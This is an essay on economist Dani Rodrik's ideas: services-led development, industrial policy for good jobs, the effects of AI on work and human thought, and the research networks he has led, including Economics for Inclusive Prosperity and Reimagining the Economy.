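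A deeper difficulty is that local service providers can sell only to local customers. Suppose 100 cooks in a town each make 10 meals a day, and new equipment lets each make 20. If lower prices raise demand from 1,000 meals to only 1,400, the town needs 70 cooks, and the other 30 have to find work elsewhere. A shirt factory that doubled its output could sell the extra shirts abroad. Rodrik answers that a growing middle class will demand more and better services, which will raise the incomes of the people who provide them. That could keep growth going, but something else has to raise incomes first.

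Célestin Monga (2020), a former chief economist of the African Development Bank, had already called blind faith in growth led by services "a dangerous illusion". He was replying to economists who thought that new technology would let poor countries export services much as they had exported goods. Rodrik agrees that exported services employ too few people. Defenders of manufacturing also argue that a factory creates work for its suppliers and spreads technology to them. Rodrik replies that export factories now import most of their parts and machines. By contrast, the Colombian discount chains D1 and Ara buy almost entirely from local suppliers, and he cites research showing that such chains raised formal employment in farming and manufacturing by several percentage points.

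The Colombian case suggests that services and manufacturing can help each other. Otaviano Canuto reached a similar conclusion in a 2018 article for the Policy Center for the New South, a Moroccan think tank. He argued that both now depend on skills, infrastructure and low business costs, so a country weak in these will struggle with either. If he is right, services cannot easily replace manufacturing as a path to development.

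Rodrik does not expect services to improve enough on their own. He and Rohan Sandhu, a colleague at the Kennedy School, argue that services must become productive enough to support rising incomes because new manufacturing technology has reduced demand for less educated workers (Rodrik and Sandhu 2024). Their longer paper, *Servicing Development*, describes programs that governments could build on. Some encourage large companies and digital platforms to use local workers and suppliers. Others train and certify very small businesses or give workers digital tools suited to local conditions. These programs show that such help is possible, but few have operated at the scale needed to help 1.5 billion workers.

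### The good-jobs argument

Rich countries have a related problem, since they lost factory jobs that had supported a middle class. Rodrik's argument about them starts from a cost that employers do not pay. Suppose a company saves $2 million a year by closing a plant, while the town loses $3 million through failing shops, lower tax revenue and poorer health. The owners close the plant because the $3 million is not in their accounts, and society is left $1 million worse off. Economists call such a cost an externality, and pollution is the usual example. A company also imposes a less visible cost on others when it could create good jobs but doesn't.

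Rodrik (2026) writes in a March column that losing a job reduces well-being several times as much as the lost income would explain. He complains that economists and the US Democratic Party, with its emphasis on "affordability", treat people mainly as consumers. Safety rules, for example, slow down housing construction, but they have also greatly reduced deaths and injuries among builders. He would sometimes accept less efficiency in return for better work.

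Governments usually act before production, through education, or after it, through taxes and benefits. Rodrik wants them to act on production as well, by influencing which jobs firms create and which technologies they use. In slides for the World Bank, he argues that minimum wages and employment subsidies are at best partly effective. Training helps in the long run, but trained workers still need productive firms to hire them.

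The textbook remedy for an externality is a tax or subsidy equal to the cost. In *Building a Good Jobs Economy*, Rodrik and Charles Sabel, a legal scholar at Columbia, argue that this works poorly for jobs because neither officials nor firms know in advance which good jobs are possible or what they would cost. They propose that a government agree on provisional goals with firms, provide help such as training or technology, and revise the terms as both sides learn. Firms that made no serious effort would lose the help.

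*Fixing Capitalism's Good Jobs Problem* (2021), which Rodrik wrote with the Harvard economist Stefanie Stantcheva, developed this into a broader program. Governments would link training to particular employers, aim industrial and regional policy directly at good jobs, and encourage labor-friendly technology, which lets workers do more instead of replacing them. Trade rules would let countries protect their labor standards, as Rodrik had already demanded in his 1997 book.

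In 2022 Rodrik turned these ideas into a proposal for the United States, *An Industrial Policy for Good Jobs*, written for the Hamilton Project, an economic policy group at the Brookings Institution. The proposal has a local part and a federal part. Locally, development agencies, colleges and employers would work together to give firms the services they need, such as customized training or management advice, in return for better jobs. Cities and states already spend heavily on tax breaks to attract companies, but Rodrik cites research by the economist Timothy Bartik showing that customized services create jobs more cheaply than tax breaks do.

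The federal part would direct innovation toward workers. Rodrik proposed a new agency, ARPA-W (the W stands for workers), modeled on DARPA, the US military research agency that funded the early internet. ARPA-W would invest in early-stage technologies that help workers without degrees do more skilled tasks. Private companies may neglect such technologies because much of the benefit goes to workers and their communities.

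Critics of industrial policy doubt that governments can choose well, and they worry that companies will capture the money. Rodrik's own study of South Africa's car industry, where the gains went mainly to BMW and Mercedes, supports the worry about capture. His collaborative approach lets officials correct bad choices, but it could make capture worse. Officials who work closely with firms and set flexible conditions depend on those firms for information and may find it hard to withdraw support. An agency like ARPA-W would also have to predict how employers will use an invention, since the same software can help a clerk or replace one.

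### Productivism, climate and global poverty

Rodrik calls the general approach productivism, meaning policy that spreads productive jobs across regions and workers instead of relying on markets or on redistribution afterwards. In *Shared Prosperity in a Fractured World* (2025) he applies it to rebuilding the middle class in rich countries, reducing global poverty and slowing climate change.

In a 2024 column, Rodrik warned that under current policies, progress on any two of these goals seemed to come at the expense of the third. For example, if the United States subsidizes only American-made electric cars, it may cut emissions and create jobs at home, but it shuts out workers in poorer countries. If rich countries instead import the cheapest clean technology, their own manufacturers may lose business.

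The book's main answer is to stop relying on manufacturing for jobs. If most good jobs in both rich and poor countries come from local services, a gain for American care workers need not be a loss for Ethiopian shopkeepers. On climate, Rodrik favors public support for green industries and credits Chinese industrial policy with making solar power cheap for everyone. Social Europe summarizes the program as an experimental industrial policy for green and productive service jobs.

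Some conflict remains. In the March 2026 column, Rodrik accepts that importing Chinese equipment is the cheapest way to expand wind and solar power, but still wants governments to look for ways to create jobs at home, as he says Spain has done. A country that pays more for its panels may install fewer of them. Services avoid the conflict between countries only if they can become productive enough to support a middle class, and whether they can is the most uncertain part of his argument.

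### AI

Artificial intelligence could provide the labor-friendly technology that Rodrik wants. In *To Work for Us, AI Must Not Think for Us*, Rodrik (2026) argues that AI is unusually well placed to help workers with less education. Automation mainly replaced people on assembly lines and in sales and clerical jobs, whereas AI can give a craftsman technical knowledge or a new customer-service agent the experience of senior colleagues. A study he links to, by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, found that an AI assistant raised the productivity of customer-service agents by about 15 percent on average, with the largest gains among the less experienced and less skilled. The study covered one company and did not establish whether such a company would later employ fewer agents.

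In his March column, Rodrik cites the economists Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and Simon Johnson, who argue that companies may choose technology that tightens control over workers and divides their jobs into narrow tasks, even when better options exist. He adds that most of the gains from digital platforms and automated warehouses have gone to companies such as Uber and Amazon. He prefers the example of long-term care, where small teams that organize their own work can improve jobs while reducing staff turnover and hospital costs. He also wants competition policy, regulation and a stronger voice for workers, so that they share in the gains.

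Others expect AI to replace workers on a scale that such policies could not prevent. In *Who Should Own the Robots?* (The New Republic, 2026), Paolo Natali argues that this displacement will make it harder to organize labor, which would weaken the workers' voice Rodrik is counting on. In *How to accelerate catch-up growth after transformative AI* (2026), Rafael Proenca asks what poor countries should do if robots come to drive economic growth, though he does not predict that they will. If they do, he thinks growth based on labor-intensive exports will probably stop working, as Rodrik believes it already has for most countries. But he advises poor countries to accumulate AI-enhanced machines, because in that case the owners of the robots will get rich.

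The disagreement is about whether human labor will remain valuable. If it does, a tool that makes a street vendor or care worker more productive can raise that person's income. If machines can do the same work for less, the tool offers little protection, and ownership matters more than productivity. Rodrik replies that companies and governments decide how to develop and use AI, so the outcome is not fixed. But each company has a reason to choose the cheaper machine, and a government that discourages it may lose business to countries that don't.

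In the April column, Rodrik wrote that he considers the replacement of human thought a greater danger than job loss. In half an hour, AI could do a data analysis that would take a research assistant several days. He still chose his own research questions, but the AI had begun to suggest those too.

He drew on a model by Acemoglu, Dingwen Kong and Asuman Ozdaglar of MIT, in which learning benefits other people as well as the learner. Suppose a nurse can study a problem, which takes time and effort worth 10. Studying brings her a benefit of 12 and gives other nurses knowledge worth 9. Without AI she studies, because 12 is more than 10. Now suppose AI gives her advice worth 8 with no effort on her part. Studying would then add only 4 to her benefit, less than the effort it takes, so she stops. Her net benefit rises by 6, from 2 to 8, but her colleagues lose 9, so together they are worse off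 by 3.

If everyone makes the same choice, the general stock of knowledge shrinks. In the model's extreme case it disappears, and AI loses the knowledge it relies on. The problem resembles the plant closure, because people ignore the effect of their decision on others. Rodrik stresses that the collapse is only a theoretical possibility and that other assumptions give better outcomes. The result depends partly on the assumption that people remain the main source of new knowledge. If AI also discovers things, the stock could grow even as people study less, although they might understand less of it.

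By November 2026, Rodrik had become more worried. In *The Five Stages of AI Grief*, Rodrik (2026) admits he had long taken comfort in the idea that AI would carry out tasks while humans supplied judgment and imagination. To test this, he asked a chatbot to advise the US president on an imagined shortage of home care aides in 2027. It wrote a detailed memo with costs and a political strategy he had not asked for. When he told it to ignore political realities, it proposed creating a national corps of young people to care for the old and converting empty offices and malls into "care districts". It also turned one of his manuscripts into a comedy routine that made him laugh out loud.

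Rodrik no longer thinks imagination will remain exclusively human, and he fears a world that needs human thought less each day. Because people control how they use AI, he refuses to accept that outcome and calls for restraint. In April he had suggested that researchers disclose how they used AI and that journals and universities give more weight to work done by humans. In November he compared AI to performance-enhancing drugs. An athlete who abstains alone is likely to lose to those who don't, which helps explain why individual willpower may not be enough to limit the use of AI.

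He also compared restraint to Ulysses, who had himself tied to the mast so that he could not follow the Sirens' song. In *Modern-day Ulysses on AI sea*, Aditya Sinha (2026) objects that Ulysses relied on his crew to restrain him, while a student or junior lawyer facing a deadline has no one to do so. Sinha wants regulators to take that role, as they do in aviation, where pilots must log three takeoffs and landings every 90 days before they may carry passengers. Other professions could require their members to complete a set number of cases, drafts or audits without AI.

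## The organizations he has led and helped found

Rodrik's proposals depend on economists studying subjects that many of them had neglected, such as bargaining power and industrial policy. Since 2019 he has helped set up organizations to encourage this. They draw on the view of economics in his book *Economics Rules* (2015), which describes the discipline as a collection of models, each valid under its own conditions. A new model usually adds to the collection without proving the older ones wrong. Rodrik thinks economists go wrong when they treat one model as the only one, and that much of their skill lies in recognizing which model fits the case.

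If many employers compete for workers, they have already bid pay up to what the last worker they hired is worth to them. If that is $12 an hour and the minimum wage is set at $13, that worker loses the job.

Suppose a cannery is the only employer in town, and each worker adds $20 an hour to its revenue. Eighty people will work there for $12, and another ten would come for $13. The cannery pays everyone the same, so hiring the ten would cost $130 an hour in wages plus a $1 raise for each of the other eighty. That makes $210, and the ten would bring in only $200, so the cannery doesn't hire them. But if the law sets a minimum wage of $13, the eighty get their raise anyway. Hiring the ten now adds only $130 to the cannery's costs, so it hires them, and both pay and employment rise. A minimum wage above $20 would still close the cannery.

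The second model also applies in towns with more than one employer, which is most towns. Suresh Naidu, a labor economist at Columbia, explained why in a 2026 podcast from Economics for Inclusive Prosperity, a network he and Rodrik helped found. Many employers can keep wages a little low, lose more workers as a result, and still make more money.

### Economics for Inclusive Prosperity

The network grew out of a workshop at Stanford in early 2018, where Rodrik, Naidu and Gabriel Zucman, a Berkeley economist known for his research on tax evasion, went to discuss what should replace neoliberalism. Rodrik had defined the term in *Rescuing Economics from Neoliberalism* (2017) as a preference for markets over government, economic incentives over social norms and private enterprise over collective action. The historians and sociologists at the workshop blamed economists for it. Naidu told ProMarket,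 a blog at the University of Chicago's business school, that the economics they were attacking did not resemble the research he saw in seminars.

In February 2019 the three launched Economics for Inclusive Prosperity, a group of academic economists who write short policy proposals. Rodrik's announcement, which The Unassuming Economist reposted as *Economics for Inclusive Prosperity (EfIP)*, named the three as co-directors and listed 11 other founding members and 10 policy briefs. The William and Flora Hewlett Foundation, a large American charity, gave it money.

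In the network's manifesto, *Economics After Neoliberalism* (2019), Naidu, Rodrik and Zucman call neoliberalism a "primitive, simplistic perversion" of modern economics. Their main reason is that every market depends on institutions, and economic theory does not determine which ones a country should choose, though economists can work out the consequences of each. A patent, for example, gives an inventor ownership of an idea for a limited time, but a government that paid for the underlying research could instead keep a share for the public. The three blame their own profession for hiding this choice. They say many economists defend free markets in public because they fear giving ammunition to "barbarians". Rodrik had lost an endorsement for his 1997 book because of the same worry.

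The briefs are more specific. Zucman proposed taxing multinational companies according to where they sell. If a company makes 30 percent of its sales in France, France would tax 30 percent of its worldwide profit, even if the company reports that profit in Bermuda. Arindrajit Dube proposed boards that would set minimum pay by industry, occupation and region, to help workers who earn too much to benefit from an ordinary minimum wage. Rodrik proposed that trade agreements let a country restrict imports that undermine its social contract, provided it could show broad support at home.

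Martin Sandbu, who had argued with Rodrik about the trilemma, called the initiative "extremely promising" in the Financial Times. But he concluded, as its founders had not, that globalization can hardly have left governments powerless if they have so many useful policies they have never tried.

The manifesto quotes Carlos Díaz-Alejandro, one of Rodrik's heroes, who wrote in 1975 that a bright graduate student could build a model to support almost any policy. If so, someone could build one for neoliberalism too, and it is hard to see why that would be a perversion of economics. Rodrik and his two co-authors answer that economists now test their models. By their count, more than 60 percent of academic publications in fields such as labor and development economics use data. Rodrik recalls that in his student days, when such work carried little prestige, prior beliefs settled most arguments.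 But the three don't always follow their own rule that the answer depends on conditions. They list as a finding that minimum wages "do not reduce employment", although the cannery example shows that this depends on the employer and on how high the minimum is.

Rodrik also thought that economists relied too heavily on existing evidence. In *An economic manifesto to build a better world* (World Economic Forum, 2019), he recalled that most leading economists of the 1930s expected havoc when Franklin Roosevelt took the dollar off gold. He asked how anyone could produce new evidence without trying something new, and he praised Roosevelt's "bold, persistent experimentation".

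### The replies

*Boston Review* published the manifesto with a set of responses. The development economist William Easterly offered to be "at least a neoliberal", since hardly anyone else would defend the position. He accepted that some government action could reduce inequality without destroying the benefits of markets, but warned of dangers in the other direction. In their reply, Naidu, Rodrik and Zucman (2019) grouped him with two other critics who defended some version of neoliberalism in the interest of the world's poor. The economist Arnold Kling, in *William Easterly feeds the trolls*, thought Easterly had been too polite. Kling would have refused to take part until Naidu, Rodrik and Zucman removed their "boo-words" and straw men, and he has a point about phrases like "market fetishism".

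Defenders of neoliberalism often point to the growth of China and India. In a revised manifesto, Naidu, Rodrik and Zucman (2020) repeated Rodrik's earlier answer that neither country had followed the neoliberal recipe. They added that if the two countries had failed, neoliberals would have blamed heavy-handed government and too much industrial policy. That is probably true, but critics of neoliberalism could likewise have blamed markets.

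In *Markets Are Political*, the philosopher Debra Satz accepts the economics but argues that it is not enough. One economist can show that selling a vote benefits both the seller and the buyer, and another can show that the sale is inefficient because it harms third parties. Satz thinks both miss the question of whether citizens should be able to sell votes at all. She also argues that if each parent picks the best school for their own child, schools will not mix races and classes, even if most citizens want them to. Citizens can get such schools only by deciding together. These choices depend on ideas of freedom, fairness and democracy, and she wants philosophers to have a larger part in the project.

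Oren Cass, a conservative policy writer, made a similar point in *Economics After Partisanship*, published in Boston Review. He wrote that economists can find market failures once someone has told them what to maximize, and asked, "But who names the game?" He complained that the three presented their own values as neutral.

They partly conceded this in 2020. They wrote that economists should be more open about their values, but they wanted to keep their own values separate from what economics can accommodate. A conservative who cares more about family and tradition than growth could use the same tools. This position is consistent, but it fits the discipline better than the network, whose proposals Naidu had told ProMarket came from "a definitely progressive vein".

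In 2023 Rodrik called the group a "loose network" that would keep publishing briefs and holding occasional events (Harvard Kennedy School, 2023). The pandemic had delayed its first conference until March of that year. In January 2026 Economics for Inclusive Prosperity started a podcast, partly to reach younger economists. In one episode, Naidu and Ilyana Kuziemko of Princeton, who is now also a co-director, discussed their research on why American inequality fell after the Second World War. They attribute part of the fall to Cold War military spending and the draft.

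Another study by Kuziemko and Naidu, with Nicholas Longuet-Marx, bears on Rodrik's argument that governments should act directly on jobs. Using American opinion polls going back to the 1940s, they found that voters without a college degree have always supported unions, minimum wages and guaranteed jobs more than graduates have. Those voters began to leave the Democratic Party when it turned from such policies toward taxes and benefits. Because the study covers what voters want, it doesn't show whether these policies would produce good jobs.

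Rodrik recalls that when the Biden administration adopted industrial policy and supported stronger unions, he wondered whether the network had won. Donald Trump's return to office ended that hope. The pandemic and competition with China had also pushed Biden toward these policies, so nobody can say how much the economists' briefs contributed.

### The International Economic Association

The network's founders came from leading American universities, which limited the range of experience they could draw on. Rodrik had a chance to work on that problem as president of the International Economic Association, a federation of national economists' societies, from 2021 to 2023. The association was founded in 1950 with UNESCO's support and holds a world congress every few years. The congress during Rodrik's presidency was in Medellín, Colombia, in December 2023.

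He also helped found its Women in Leadership in Economics initiative, which supports research on women's position in the profession and tries to give them more influence in it. He and his co-authors had made a practical case for such efforts in the 2020 manifesto, calling it "a safe bet" that a more diverse profession would reach more diverse conclusions about policy. Naidu sees this happening already, as economists pay more attention to children and gender equality now that more of them are women.

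In a 2025 study, Rodrik, Ernest Aigner and Jacob Greenspon examined where authors in economics journals work. They found that economists based in developing countries had increased their presence mainly in lower-ranked journals and were still rare in the leading ones. If the right model depends on local conditions, their scarcity there affects the quality of research as well as fairness, because an economist in Nairobi may notice that an assumption fails in Kenya when one in Boston does not. However, counting authors by workplace understates the variety of their backgrounds. Rodrik, for example, grew up in Istanbul but counts as an author from the United States.

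### Reimagining the Economy

Rodrik's largest project concerns places that have lost their industries. In August 2021 he and Gordon Hanson, an economist who had measured the damage from Chinese imports, sent the Hewlett Foundation a proposal titled *Reimagining the Economy*. They argued that economists had long opposed industrial policy partly because they had little data on what its programs achieved and fell back on ideology instead. Randomized trials had already persuaded many economists to support antipoverty programs, and Hanson and Rodrik hoped that better data would persuade them to support local jobs policy too.

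They planned a public database of tax breaks, worker training, business advice and similar programs in American cities, counties and states since 1980, with matching data for some developing countries. They also wanted economists to learn from the people who run such programs, because much of what those people know never reaches academic journals.

Hewlett gave $7.5 million for the first five years. The grant was one of several for new economic thinking, including others to MIT, Howard and Johns Hopkins, that totaled more than $40 million. Hanson told the Harvard Kennedy School that the work called for humility, since jobs policies in distressed communities had rarely succeeded.

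The project opened in October 2022 with a disagreement about what had gone wrong. The Harvard Kennedy School reported that Edward Glaeser, who chaired Harvard's economics department, blamed rules that protect insiders, such as strict professional licensing and limits on new housing. The political theorist Danielle Allen thought economists worried too much about efficiency and redistribution, and wanted workers to have more say in decisions. Glaeser's diagnosis implies that government should mainly remove barriers, while Rodrik wants it to take on new tasks.

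Hanson, Rodrik and Rohan Sandhu, who co-founded the project, have since studied how American programs for struggling places fit together. They describe "policy supply chains" that carry money from Washington to local recipients. For example, a federal retraining grant might go first to a state agency and then to a community college, which has to find both the laid-off workers and an employer willing to hire them. The steps in these chains are loosely connected because many separate federal, state and local agencies run the programs. A town's training and business programs may therefore do little to help each other.

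Other studies from the project examine where good jobs are and how countries grow. Hanson and Enrico Moretti found that manufacturing's share of good jobs in the United States has fallen sharply since 1980, and that good jobs for workers without a degree have shifted toward construction. Rodrik and his co-authors found that during recent growth spurts in Africa, workers moved out of farming and productivity rose among those who stayed. But productivity fell in the modern sectors, which is a poor sign for growth that depends on moving people into them.

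Rodrik also reviewed research on industrial policy with Réka Juhász and Nathan Lane. He concludes from the newer studies that industrial policy can be very effective in some settings. With Mariana Mazzucato, he examined the conditions that governments can attach to their support for companies, which are relevant to the risk that companies will just keep the money.

Little of this measures whether a local program creates jobs. Of the studies featured on the project's Harvard Kennedy School page, the closest is Greenspon and Hanson's, which examines the long-run employment effects of oil and gas pipelines that the US government built during the Second World War. A pipeline is very different from a training course or advice for small firms. Rodrik still relies on outside research, such as Timothy Bartik's, for the claim that such services create jobs cheaply. The database could eventually supply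 evidence if it lets economists compare places that had a program with similar places that did not.

The project scheduled the launch of its Global Economic Transformation Initiative for May 4, 2026, at a Harvard Kennedy School meeting on economic development. The meeting's program included a session on whether countries can grow through services without first building factories, and who might lose out if they do.

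Rodrik, Hanson and Sandhu explained the thinking in a column, *The global economic transformation will be local* (Oman Observer). They argue that an old industrial town in Ohio and a poor region of Kenya now have similar problems and need similar tools. National governments should provide money and direction, including for AI, so that a few large companies do not control it. But local governments, charities and social enterprises would do most of the work. Their examples include Harambee, which helps young South Africans find work, and Kuza, which offers short lessons to people in rural Kenya.

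In 2021 Hanson and Rodrik had complained that local efforts in the United States were small and uncoordinated. The column recommends better coordination and more flexible funding, and its authors think policies can succeed without large subsidies. They give no figures for how many jobs Harambee or Kuza has created, so the case for expanding such programs still depends mostly on what they might achieve.

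### The Partnership on AI

In 2026 Rodrik also joined the Partnership on AI's steering committee on AI, labor and the economy. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and other technology companies founded the Partnership in 2016 as a nonprofit where companies, academics and civil-society groups could discuss how to develop AI responsibly. Rodrik can use his seat to argue for labor-friendly technology to some of the companies that develop AI, although the Partnership cannot make them follow its advice.
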